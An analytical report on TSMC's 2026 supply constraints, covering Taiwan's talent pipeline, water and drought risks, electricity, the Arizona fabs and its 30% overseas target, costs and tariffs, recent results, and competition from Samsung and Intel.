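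Taiwan registered about 107,800 births in 2025, the fewest on record and 20% fewer than in 2024. That is 4.6 births per 1,000 people. If TSMC's rate is five times as high, its 90,557 employees have about 2,100 babies a year. TSMC planned to hire about 8,000 people in 2025, so Wei was right that the babies would not be enough. But the higher rate would be weak evidence of how well TSMC supports parents, because most of its employees are of an age to start families, while a fifth of Taiwan's people are 65 or older and many others are children.

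The babies of 2025 will not finish university until the late 2040s. The number of graduates before then depends on births that have already happened, shown here to the nearest thousand:

| Year of birth | Births | Turn 22 in |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 305,000 | 2022 |
| 2004 | 216,000 | 2026 |
| 2010 | 167,000 | 2032 |
| 2012 | 229,000 | 2034 |
| 2020 | 165,000 | 2042 |
| 2025 | 108,000 | 2047 |

The number of people turning 22 in Taiwan is 29% lower in 2026 than it was in 2022, so low birth rates are already part of the problem. The number dips in 2032 and then recovers for a few years. The long decline that worries Wei starts in the second half of the 2030s, well after the fabs TSMC is now building reach full output.

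On the rough assumption that a quarter of each age group takes an engineering degree, Taiwan will produce about 54,000 engineers in 2026 and 27,000 in 2047. TSMC plans to hire 8,000 people, about 15% of the 2026 figure, although it also hires technicians, experienced staff and people abroad. Chip designers such as MediaTek, packaging companies and server makers recruit from the same graduates.

Counts of unfilled jobs are less reliable, because companies often advertise before they need anyone and an engineer who changes jobs fills one opening but creates another. The recruitment site 104 Job Bank found about 35,000 openings a month in Taiwan's chip industry in early 2022, near the peak of the previous boom.

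### Pay, universities and automation

TSMC competes for talent mainly through high pay. It spent NT$396.1 billion on pay and benefits worldwide in 2025, according to its sustainability report for that year. That averages about NT$4.4 million ($140,000) per employee, several times the average pay in Taiwan.

About half of this depends on profit. TSMC's board approved roughly NT$206 billion in bonuses and profit sharing for 2025, up from NT$141 billion for 2024. Both amounts were 12% of net income, so employees receive more when profit rises and less when it falls, as in 2023, when the total fell by about a sixth.

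TSMC has managed to expand its workforce by 59%, from about 57,000 at the end of 2020 to 90,557 at the end of 2025. It also keeps most of its employees. About 7% left in 2021, but fewer than 4% did in 2023 and again in 2024. Profit sharing does not easily explain this improvement, because bonuses fell in the same year that turnover did. Other chip companies were hiring less in 2023, which probably gave people fewer reasons to leave.

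TSMC's high pay also moves part of the shortage to its suppliers when it draws engineers away from them. Wei had said on 4 June that TSMC's machine makers were waiting for components, so TSMC has an interest in its suppliers finding enough staff, even when it competes with them for the same people.

The government is trying to increase the supply of talent. Since 2021 it has let universities admit more students in chip-related subjects and has set up graduate colleges with money from industry. Together, the new colleges take only a few hundred students a year. Kaohsiung City Government (2026) described a larger project in the south, where TSMC is building N2 fabs. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University began teaching at a Kaohsiung branch in September 2025, and National Tsing Hua University planned to follow a year later. The city expects the project to eventually bring together more than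 4,050 students, researchers and company staff. The first master's students will graduate in about 2027, so the branches can't have done much to ease the shortage yet.

Foreign recruitment could work faster. *Industry's need for water, electricity will be met*, by Yeh and Chung, reports that Lai said at the ceremony that Taiwan had relaxed its rules so that anyone who met the criteria could come and work. Easier permits remove one obstacle, but engineers with the right experience also have offers from the United States, Japan and South Korea, and much of the work in a Taiwanese fab is done in Mandarin.

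Modern TSMC fabs are already highly automated. Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines and software schedules the work, so most of the people are there to solve problems. TSMC has still needed more of them. Output can be measured in mask layers, each of which is one patterned layer on one wafer. Dividing TSMC's total water use by its published water use per layer gives about 690 million layers in 2021 and 830 million in 2025. Output grew by 20% on this measure, while the workforce grew by 39%. Many of the new employees worked in research, in packaging or at fabs not yet in full production, so the fabs already running may well have become more efficient.

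### Why a fab needs so much water

Many steps in chipmaking leave chemicals or particles on the wafer that the fab has to rinse off. Tap water would contaminate the wafer because it contains salts, bacteria and specks of dirt larger than the features on the chip. Fabs therefore make ultrapure water by filtering tap water, forcing it through membranes and removing nearly all the dissolved ions. They also use large amounts of ordinary water for cooling and cleaning exhaust gases.

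TSMC's *A Practitioner of Green Power*, a chapter of its 2025 sustainability report, gives daily tap water use in four parts of Taiwan. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres.

| Area | TSMC's use (m³ a day) | Regional supply (m³ a day) | TSMC's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu | 98,000 | 660,000 | 14.8% |
| Taichung | 62,000 | 1,600,000 | 3.9% |
| Tainan | 120,000 | 970,000 | 12.4% |
| Kaohsiung | 19,000 | 1,680,000 | 1.1% |

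These add up to 299,000 m³ a day. Trucks could replace only a small part of this water. If each carried 20 m³, TSMC would need about 15,000 truckloads a day to supply all its Taiwanese fabs, or 900 a day to make up for a 15% cut in Tainan.

A single AI chip needs a modest amount of water. TSMC's total tap water use, including its subsidiaries abroad, came to about 8,500 litres for each wafer it shipped in 2025. Divided among the 22 accelerators in the earlier example, that is a little under 400 litres each. The real figure is higher because a leading-edge wafer has more layers than average and the interposer also needs water.

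TSMC recycles about 86% of the water from its manufacturing processes. In 2025, it recycled about 2.5 litres for every litre of tap water it took in. Even so, it used 8.8% more water per layer than in 2010, missing its target of a 2.7% reduction. New fabs were the main reason. Several were still testing their production lines, and together with other recently built sites they took about 20% of TSMC's tap water while producing relatively little. Without them, water use per layer would have been 13.2% below the 2010 level. As long as TSMC keeps opening fabs, some will be using water before they produce many chips.

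TSMC is also looking for water that doesn't depend on rain. Treated wastewater from cities and factories replaced 18% of its supply in Taiwan in 2025. A plant at Qiaotou was due to start sending 25,500 m³ a day to TSMC's Kaohsiung fab in 2026, more than the company used in the whole area the year before. TSMC also signed contracts in 2025 for another 136,000 m³ a day of desalinated seawater, equal to 45% of its current use in Taiwan. Most of that water depends on large desalination plants planned for Hsinchu and Tainan, which are not due to open until about 2028.

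### The drought of 2021

Taiwan gets plenty of rain, but most of it falls between May and October, much of it during typhoons. Its rivers are short and steep, so rain that doesn't land above a reservoir soon runs into the sea. In 2020, for the first time in 56 years, no typhoon made landfall. That left the reservoirs far too low at the start of the dry winter and led to the worst drought in Taiwan's recorded history.

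The government cut off farmers' water first, stopping irrigation in parts of northern Taiwan in the autumn of 2020 and extending the ban to the centre and south over the winter. The ban eventually covered about 74,000 hectares, roughly a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated farmland. Farmers received compensation for leaving their fields empty, but this was less help to the people who sold them seedlings, hired out machines or milled their rice. Some farmers objected that they were giving up their crops so that chip factories could keep running.

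Industry faced milder limits. The government told large users in the driest areas to cut consumption in stages, by up to 15%. TSMC recycled more water, drew groundwater from building sites and in February 2021 began buying it by the truckload. From 6 April, more than a million households and businesses in Miaoli, Taichung and northern Changhua had no tap water two days a week. Science parks in the area kept their supply on those days in return for reducing their consumption.

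Hsinchu avoided this kind of rationing partly because a new pipeline from neighbouring Taoyuan, where the reservoir was fuller, had opened early that year. The pipeline could carry up to 200,000 m³ a day. Heavy rain came at the end of May, and the government lifted the restrictions in June.

TSMC said throughout that the drought had not affected production, and its results support this. It shipped 14.2 million wafers in 2021, up from 12.4 million in 2020. But it estimated that a once-in-ten-years drought would reduce annual revenue by 0.7% to 1.1%, as Taipei Times (2021) reported that September. That would be $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion of its 2025 revenue.

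The fabs kept running through the 2021 drought largely because the government could take water from other users. Farming accounts for about 70% of Taiwan's water use, so stopping irrigation on even part of the land frees more water than all the chip factories need. A single dry year is therefore unlikely to reduce chip output. But TSMC's water supply in a drought depends on a political decision to put fabs ahead of farms, which gets harder to defend as TSMC's share of the water rises.

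### The reservoirs in 2026

Southern Taiwan had another severe drought in 2023, and in the spring of 2026 the reservoirs were low again. On 8 April Wu Cheng-wen, the minister responsible for the science parks, said their water and energy supplies were stable for the next two months, according to Washinmura's *Rainfall injection, Wu Cheng-wen* (2026). That period would have ended around 8 June, which helps explain why Wei was thinking about trucks in May.

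The rain arrived in early June, but after a week of it Zengwen Reservoir, Taiwan's largest, was just over 20% full, according to a Central News Agency headline on the day of Wei's speech. That is roughly 100 million m³, or about a hundred days of tap water for the Tainan region if farmers took none of it. Premier Cho Jung-tai said the same day that he checked the reservoir levels first and the stock market second when he reached his office (Chang, 2026, *Premier Cho Jung-tai*).

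Lai said that the plan to link the reservoirs, known as the Pearl Chain or Pearl Necklace, was almost complete and would resolve concerns about water. Cho, however, said that Miaoli, Taichung and Hsinchu still had to be connected, though the southern part was largely finished, with pipes running from Zengwen to Nanhua Reservoir and on to Kaohsiung. TSMC's share of the local water supply is highest in Hsinchu.

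Links between regions help when one of them has water to spare, as 2021 showed. But a weak typhoon season can leave most of western Taiwan dry at the same time, and additional sources then matter more. In October the government finished a project in Pingtung that draws water from beneath the bed of the Laonong River. It can supply households and high-tech industry in the south with 100,000 m³ a day, a third of what TSMC uses in Taiwan. 林 (2026) reported in *屏東荖濃溪伏流水工程竣工！高屏溪日供水增至90萬噸 有望穩定南部高科技用水* that riverbed water in the Gaoping River basin could now provide 900,000 m³ a day, up from 350,000 in 2017.

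TSMC's third-quarter revenue beat its own forecast, so any water problems over the summer were too small to show in its sales. The next test of the water supply will come in spring 2027, at the end of another dry season.

### Power and land

*TCAN Welcomes TSMC's More Ambitious Net-Zero Pathway* (Chao, 2026) reports that TSMC's fabs in Taiwan used 2.94 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of renewable electricity in 2025, 11.4% of their total electricity use. That total was therefore about 26 TWh, or roughly 9% of all the electricity used in Taiwan. Chao, research director of a climate campaign group, estimated that it could reach about 40 TWh by 2030. The additional 14 TWh would take 1.6 gigawatts of generating capacity running day and night, which is more than a large nuclear reactor produces, and Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025.

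At the ceremony, Lai said that Taiwan's power system consistently had an operating reserve of 20%, which is the generating capacity left over after meeting demand at a given moment. This shows that Taiwan had enough power stations in June 2026, but not that it would have enough fuel for them.

Fuel was the more pressing worry that spring because of the war between the United States and Iran, which began around the end of February. Taiwan produces about half of its electricity from natural gas, and even a short power cut can ruin wafers in the middle of a step. It imports almost all of the gas as a liquid, by ship. About a third has come from Qatar, whose tankers must pass Iran's coast in the Strait of Hormuz. Gas is harder to store for long periods than water in a reservoir, and Taiwan requires importers to store only about 11 days' supply. Replacement cargoes can come from Australia or the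 United States, but they take time to arrive and cost more when Japan and South Korea are also looking for them.

On land, Lai said the government had provided 1,305 hectares for science parks over the past ten years, and that this should meet TSMC's needs. Companies have already built on much of that land, but TSMC is still finding sites. In July Wu announced that TSMC would put three more packaging plants in the second phase of Chiayi Science Park, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026). Land in Taiwan therefore limits where TSMC can build, especially near its research centre in Hsinchu, more than whether it can build at all.

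### Which shortage limits TSMC?

None of the five explains why TSMC could not fill its orders in 2026. Its leading-edge fabs were running full, so they had enough water, power and staff. TSMC needed more clean rooms and machines, and extra engineers could not have produced many more wafers without them.

Talent matters most for the next step, bringing a new fab to full output. TSMC needs experienced engineers to find what causes the defects that spoil so many large AI dies there. Wei's ranking makes sense if he was thinking about how quickly TSMC could grow. If its workforce grows as fast in the five years to 2030 as in the previous five, it will reach about 144,000. That means adding almost 11,000 people a year, equal to a fifth of Taiwan's engineering graduates by the rough estimate above.

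Electricity looks like the greater threat to expansion within Taiwan by 2030, though Wei said little about it in Pingtung. TSMC can recruit engineers abroad and train new ones, and it can get through a dry spring with recycled and trucked water. It has no comparable substitute for an additional 14 TWh of electricity a year, and nearly nine-tenths of the electricity its Taiwanese fabs use is still not renewable. A fab in another country would use that country's grid and hire many of its workers there, though it would still need experienced people from Taiwan at the start.

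## Production in Arizona and the slipping 30% target

TSMC's largest expansion outside Taiwan is in Phoenix, Arizona. On 4 June, Wei told shareholders that it would take "a very long time" for American fabs to satisfy American customers. Only one Phoenix fab was in production then, and that was still the case in early December. North American customers account for three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, but the Phoenix fab probably makes 1% to 2% of TSMC's wafers.

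### The site in December 2026

The first fab has been making chips on N4, part of the 5-nanometer generation, since late 2024. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* described the fab's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan, though TSMC has not published the figures. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the fab was contributing to profits by July.

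TSMC does not publish the fab's output either, but Apple, its largest customer, said the fab was making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). At 580 good phone dies per wafer, as in the earlier example, that would take about 172,000 wafers a year, or 14,000 a month. Apple may need fewer wafers, because some of the chips are for watches and are probably smaller. TSMC originally planned in 2020 for 20,000 wafers a month, which would be 1.4% of its current total capacity.

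The fab also makes processors for Nvidia and AMD. AI processors from Phoenix still have to go to Asia for CoWoS packaging, because TSMC only began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026.

| Plant | Node | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | N4 | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | N3 | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | N2, A16 | Under construction, machines due September 2027 | By 2030 |
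| Fab 4 | N2, A16 | Early construction | No date |
| Fab 5 | Not announced | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No date |
| Fab 6 | Not announced | Planned | No date |
| First packaging plant | – | Early construction | No date |

TSMC's Arizona schedule has recently moved earlier. A previous schedule from NIST, the American standards agency that managed the government's chip subsidies, had the second fab starting production in 2028. In January 2026 Wei changed this to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The third fab may also start early, in the spring or summer of 2028, if it takes as long as the second to go from the arrival of the machines to volume production.

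Even that would be more than two years after N2 production began in Taiwan. AMD, for example, already sells its sixth-generation EPYC server processors and plans to make them on the 2-nanometer process in Phoenix, but GeekRadar found no date for the Arizona-made versions.

### 30% of what?

TSMC aimed to have around 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips in Arizona once it had finished all the fabs it had announced there. The N4 and N3 fabs do not count towards the target, so the share in December 2026 is zero. TSMC did not set a separate date for reaching 30%.

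Because the target is a share, it gets harder to reach whenever TSMC expands in Taiwan. If *A* is the capacity in Arizona and *T* the capacity in Taiwan, and no other country has any:

A / (A + T) = 0.30, so A = 0.43 × T

To reach the 30% target, Arizona would need about 64,000 wafers a month if Taiwan had 150,000, or 129,000 if Taiwan had 300,000. Wei has described the Arizona site as a future "gigafab cluster", which means more than 100,000 wafers a month, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki. That total would include N4 and N3 wafers.

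In October Wei said TSMC would build 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad, according to 张. If all the fabs were the same size and every foreign one were a 2-nanometer fab in Arizona, the foreign share would be 28% to 32%. But the foreign projects include 3-nanometer fabs in Arizona and Japan, so TSMC is very unlikely to reach 30% in this round of building.

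### Permits and construction workers

On 4 June, Wei said the 30% target was becoming hard to achieve. He blamed delays in getting environmental permits and a shortage of construction workers, according to The Standard.

Air permits are a particular problem in Phoenix because the area exceeds federal limits for ozone, and fabs emit solvent vapours that help form it. The government can speed up the process. TSMC broke ground on its third fab in April 2025, instead of later that year as planned, after discussing faster permits with the federal government and obtaining an air permit, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025). Wei was still complaining about permits 14 months later, so that quick approval evidently had not solved the problem for later fabs.

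The labour shortage was already a problem in 2023, when TSMC postponed production at its first fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people experienced in installing chipmaking machines. It brought in specialists from Taiwan, which Arizona's building unions opposed, and the fab started a few months ahead of the revised date. Intel's fabs and new data centers in the Phoenix area need many of the same electricians and pipefitters. TSMC now expects its whole project to create more than 40,000 construction jobs over several years, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026).

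TSMC will also need more people to run the fabs. It employs about 3,500 people in Arizona and expects the finished site to have more than 18,000, which would mean hiring at least 14,500 more. Many of them will need training from experienced engineers, who are already scarce in Taiwan.

These difficulties don't rule out the earlier date for the second fab, because TSMC finished that building in 2025 and can speed up the installation of machines without a new building permit or thousands of construction workers. The 30% target, however, depends on fabs that TSMC has barely begun.

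### From $165 billion to $265 billion

Six weeks after calling the target hard to reach, Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona. TSMC's commitment had grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $65 billion by 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025.

The $165 billion plan covered six chip fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. On the July call, Wei said the new money would pay for "probably additional four or more fabs", and confirmed to Sunny Lin of UBS that this number combined chip fabs and packaging plants. The City of Phoenix nevertheless described all four as 2-nanometer or more advanced fabs, and repeated the 30% figure without mentioning Wei's doubts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counted 12 chip and packaging facilities in total, which matches Wei's answer.

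TSMC had bought a second parcel of land in Arizona by January 2026, and Wei said in June that the two parcels should be enough for the next ten years. The whole site covers 2,000 acres (about 800 hectares) and the first parcel about 1,100, so the second is around 900. By October TSMC was also evaluating sites in other states, including Texas.

TSMC has still not given a schedule for spending the $100 billion. Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna asked in July whether it would take three years or five. Wei said the company had a plan, but the timing would depend on the market and customers' demand. The older $165 billion plan already ran past 2030, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). If TSMC spread the new money over ten years, it would come to $10 billion a year, about a sixth of its 2026 capital spending.

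At the 4 December ceremony for the fifth fab, Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion, and President Donald Trump, standing beside him, said this brought TSMC's total Arizona investment to $365 billion. Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) reported that TSMC then said the official figure was still $265 billion and that Wei had been referring to the July announcement. The White House stood by $365 billion. TSMC's figure is more credible, because the company is investing its own money and still planned 12 facilities.

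At the same event, TSMC said it would bring A14 to Arizona, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said she expected AMD to be among its first users there. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028, but it has not given a year for Arizona.

### What it costs

TSMC expects its new fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points in the early stages of the expansion, and by three to four points later. On 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, two to three points would be $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion.

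The loss depends on how much of TSMC's revenue comes from these fabs and on how much less profitable they are:

margin lost = foreign share of revenue × (margin in Taiwan − margin abroad)

TSMC has not published the foreign share. The table assumes a 70% margin in Taiwan and the same selling prices everywhere.

| | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign share of revenue (assumed) | 10% | 20% |
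| Margin lost (points) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Margin abroad | 45% | 52.5% |
| Cost of $100 of wafers in Taiwan | $30 | $30 |
| Cost of $100 of wafers abroad | $55 | $47.50 |
| Extra cost abroad | 83% | 58% |

In this example, each foreign wafer becomes cheaper to make, but the total loss grows because there are more of them. Part of the extra cost is temporary, since TSMC has to pay for all of a new fab's machines before the fab runs at full capacity. The rest comes from more expensive construction and labour, smaller fabs and more distant suppliers. The lithography machines cost about the same in both places.

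Customers and American taxpayers pay some of the extra cost of making chips in Arizona. Su said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost AMD between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. The Biden administration awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants, and a 2025 law raised the tax credit for investment in chip factories to 35% for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. That deadline may be one reason TSMC broke ground in December on a fab that has no production date.

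### Washington's case and Taiwan's objections

The American government's main argument for making chips in Arizona is security of supply. Nearly all of TSMC's leading-edge chips come from Taiwan, which has frequent earthquakes and which China claims as its territory. A blockade or war could cut American companies off from the processors they need for data centers, phones and weapons. Arizona's fabs would offer only limited protection until chips can be packaged there too.

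Washington has used tariffs to secure investment from TSMC. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that without them TSMC "never would have done" the previous $100 billion expansion, as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Commerce Department likewise attributed the July 2026 pledge to the trade deal the United States and Taiwan announced in January. Under that deal, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan is to support another $250 billion of investment in the supply chain.

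The deal also rewards companies for continuing to build. While a Taiwanese chipmaker is constructing a fab in the United States, it can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying US national security tariffs on chips. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times. A fab planned for 30,000 wafers a month would allow tariff-free imports of 75,000 a month during construction and 45,000 afterwards.

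Wei gave a different reason for the July pledge, "strong multi-year demand from our leading US customers". The two explanations are hard to separate. Customers did press TSMC to open the second fab sooner, but fear of tariffs on Taiwanese chips is one reason to want American-made ones.

In Taiwan, many people worry about the "silicon shield", the idea that other countries will help defend the island because they depend on its chips. If Arizona could replace Taiwan's fabs, those countries would have less reason to defend it. Others fear that suppliers and engineers will follow TSMC abroad. After the March 2025 pledge, Ma Ying-jeou, a former president from the opposition Kuomintang party, accused the government of selling TSMC to Trump as a protection fee. The government has refused some American demands. When Lutnick said he wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States,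 Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun replied in February 2026 that this was impossible.

Taiwan also restricts which technology TSMC may use abroad. In late 2025, officials described a rule that foreign fabs must stay two generations behind those in Taiwan. Depending on how they count generations, N2 could start in Arizona around 2028, when A14 starts in Taiwan, and A14 could not start in Arizona until the 2030s. The rule allows a 30% share but delays the fabs that would count towards it.

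Only a small share of TSMC's newest production is moving abroad so far, which weakens the fear that Taiwan will soon lose its silicon shield. Wei told shareholders that TSMC manufactures most efficiently in Taiwan and has its best people there.

### More chips, or the same chips made elsewhere?

Whether Arizona adds to the world's chip supply depends on what limits TSMC's production. If TSMC is short of land, power or clean rooms in Taiwan, a fab in Phoenix adds wafers that it could not have made there. If it is short of lithography machines, every machine it sends to Phoenix is one fewer for Tainan or Kaohsiung, so the Arizona fabs mainly move production.

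The second fab probably adds to supply, because TSMC needed more room for N3 and using a finished building is quicker than starting a new one. The first fab may also help indirectly, since N4 wafers from Phoenix can replace some of the output TSMC gives up when it converts N5 lines in Tainan.

This is harder to say of the later fabs. Lithography machines will probably still be scarce in September 2027, when the third fab will need them. TSMC might otherwise have installed those machines in Taiwan, where it has more experienced staff. The first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to volume production, compared with a little over two for Fab 18 in Tainan. For a fab making 30,000 wafers a month, each year of delay means 360,000 fewer wafers.

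Arizona's higher costs matter less for total supply, because TSMC has enough cash to build both there and in Taiwan. By the 2030s, ASML should be making many more machines, and Taiwan may be short of electricity. The later Arizona fabs could then add capacity that TSMC would struggle to build at home, but they will come too late for customers waiting in 2026.

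## July to December 2026: results, new capacity and rival suppliers

In the six months after Wei's warning, TSMC sold more than it had forecast and still could not fill its orders. On 16 July it reported second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion, at the top of its published forecast, and a gross margin of 67.7%. On that day's call, Wei raised his 2026 growth forecast from more than 30% to slightly above 40%, and Huang raised the range for capital spending from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. In October Wei raised the growth forecast again, to about 44%, while Huang left the spending range unchanged.

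### Sales since the warning

TSMC (2026) reported revenue of NT$417.0 billion for May, the last full month before the shareholders' meeting. In October, the latest month with published figures, revenue reached a record NT$586.9 billion, 41% more than in May. 黃 (2026), in *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*, pointed to both AI and Apple, which stocks up on chips for its new iPhones in the autumn.

Year-over-year revenue growth rose from 30% in May to 60% in October, but exchange rates exaggerate the improvement. In the third quarter, revenue grew 50.9% in Taiwan dollars but only 41.2% in US dollars, a difference Nordqvist attributed to currency movements.

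TSMC's earnings per share rose 8% between the second and third quarters, from NT$27.25 to NT$29.43. But the second-quarter figure included NT$2.24 from gains on its shares in Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese foundry. Without those gains, earnings per share rose almost 18%, about as fast as revenue.

### The full-year sum

TSMC's forecast for the whole of 2026 should agree with its guidance for the fourth quarter, and it does:

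| | US$ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | 122.0 |
| Revenue in 2026 at 44% growth | 175.7 |
| Revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 | 122.8 |
| Left for the fourth quarter | 52.9 |
| Fourth-quarter guidance | 52.3–54.3 |

The remainder is $0.4 billion below the middle of the guidance. The guidance implies growth of 43.5% to 45.2% for the year, so the 44% is the same forecast in another form and is not additional evidence for it.

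October's sales are a better test. TSMC assumed an exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar. At that rate, it could reach the top of its guidance with sales of about NT$570 billion in each of November and December, 3% less than in October. But EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026) converted the October figure at about NT$33. If that rate lasts, TSMC will have to match October's record in both months just to reach the middle of its guidance. TSMC is due to publish its November revenue on 10 December.

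The forecast of "more than 30%" growth that Wei repeated in June now looks very cautious, closer to a minimum than to a best guess. After the second-quarter results, TSMC needed only about $82.5 billion of revenue in the second half to grow 30%, and it is heading for $100 billion, a fifth more. It can't have found all the capacity for those sales after June, because a leading-edge wafer takes several months to make and many of the wafers it sold in the third quarter were already in its fabs when Wei spoke.

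### Thirteen fabs in Taiwan

Wei said in July that TSMC was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan "over the next several years". In October he repeated that number and added five or six abroad, for a total of 18 or 19. This fits the "nearly 20" fabs under construction that *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported from the October call. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* reported nearly 25. 张 gave 25 in the summary and 20 in the transcript.

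Wei did not say how large the 13 plants would be, or how many would make wafers and how many would package chips, so their chip output is hard to estimate. They presumably include fabs TSMC had already announced, such as its new N3 fab in Tainan.

At its technology symposium in the spring, TSMC showed a chart of N2 capacity growing by around 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. When Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked in July if that was still right, Wei said, "now is bigger". By October he expected N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. Assuming the same 2026 capacity, that would be at least 18% more N2 wafers in 2027 than the spring chart showed.

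TSMC's total capacity grows much more slowly. It has historically risen by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, and TSMC plans to put most of the future increase into its advanced nodes. Seven percent of 17 million wafers a year is about 100,000 a month. If all of that went to advanced nodes, it would add the equivalent of three-fifths of the N3 target Zeng reported in March.

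Capacity does not grow in proportion to spending. When asked why the 2026 budget had grown since January, Wei named higher demand first and inflation second. The midpoint of the budget range rose by $8 billion. If TSMC's building and equipment costs rose by 5%, about $2.7 billion of that increase would cover higher prices without adding capacity.

Huang declined to give figures for the following years. In January he had said that spending over the next three years would be "significantly higher" than the $101 billion spent in the previous three, and in July he said it would be "even more significantly higher". Analysts' average forecast for TSMC's 2027 spending is $75 billion, according to 张, while Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. If the average forecast is right, TSMC will spend about $137 billion across 2026 and 2027, more than in the previous three years combined.

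TSMC can afford its spending on fabs and machines. In the third quarter, its operations brought in about NT$920 billion in cash, twice what it spent on them, and its cash and marketable securities rose from $110 billion to $126 billion.

### Short of machines, but no bottlenecks

On 4 June Wei told reporters that TSMC was short of machines for making advanced chips. Six weeks later, Huang told analysts, "we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans."

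Both statements can be true because a company plans around the machines it expects to get. Suppose TSMC wants 30 lithography machines next year, but ASML can promise only 20. If TSMC plans its fabs for 20 and all 20 arrive on time, the plan isn't delayed, even though TSMC has 10 fewer machines than it wanted.

Later events fit this reading. TSMC has not announced a delay to any of its N3 fabs, and it brought forward the start of its second Arizona fab.

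Huang's July statement was still too broad. On the same call, Wei said that chip testers were in short supply and that TSMC shifted money to whichever machines were holding up production. A shortage that spending can fix within a few months may not delay a fab, but it reduces output until it is fixed.

TSMC's capital spending fell from $15.7 billion in the second quarter to $13.8 billion in the third. Late machine deliveries or the timing of payments could explain the drop. TSMC kept its budget for the year unchanged, which suggests that Huang expected spending to catch up.

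### No date for balance

In January Wei hoped that the gap between supply and demand would be narrow in 2028 and 2029. He has not given an earlier date since. When Hariharan asked in July if TSMC would still be short at the end of 2027, Wei replied, "You want me to give you a guarantee, right?" He then said demand would be strong through 2029 or 2030 but did not say when supply would catch up.

The reports from October differ slightly. 박 wrote that TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. According to 郑, Wei said the gap was still large, but he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded. Wei may have been looking beyond 2027. In both accounts, TSMC was less hopeful about the near future than in January, when Wei had expected the new spending to help a little in 2027.

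A growing company can fall further behind because demand starts from a higher level than supply. If TSMC can make 100 wafers and customers want 140, the shortfall is 40. Raise output by 25%, and these are the results at different rates of demand growth:

| Demand growth | Wafers wanted | Wafers made | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 154 | 125 | 29 |
| 18% | 165 | 125 | 40 |
| 25% | 175 | 125 | 50 |
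| 40% | 196 | 125 | 71 |

With these numbers, the shortfall shrinks only if demand grows by less than 18%. In January, TSMC forecast that AI accelerator revenue would grow by more than 50% a year, and in July Wei called the outlook "stronger and stronger and stronger". Part of that growth comes from higher prices per wafer, so wafer demand should grow more slowly than revenue, but probably still by more than 18%.

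### Samsung and Intel

Customers who can't get enough leading-edge chips from TSMC have two alternatives, Samsung and Intel. Wei dismissed both in June, telling shareholders that TSMC had beaten its competitors before and would keep doing so, Nikkei Asia reported.

In July, Charlie Chan pressed Wei on the competition, pointing out that Samsung was earning huge profits from memory that it could spend on its foundry, that Intel had US government support, and that several American chip companies were talking to them. Wei said money and government help were welcome but were no shortcut, and that a foundry wins through its technology, manufacturing and customers' trust. Chan had also asked whether rivals might reserve more of ASML's machines, but Wei didn't answer. That was the better question, because any machine Samsung receives in 2028 would be unavailable to TSMC.

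Samsung's foundry business is small compared with TSMC's. Based on Counterpoint's market shares, it took in about $4 billion in the third quarter. TSMC's revenue grew by $6.5 billion from the second quarter to the third. Even if Samsung doubled its quarterly foundry revenue, it would add less than TSMC did in that one quarter.

Samsung's best-known foundry order is from Tesla, which in July 2025 signed a $16.5 billion contract that runs to the end of 2033. Samsung plans to make the chips at a new fab in Taylor, Texas. Spread evenly, the contract is worth about $2 billion a year, or an eighth of Samsung's current foundry revenue.

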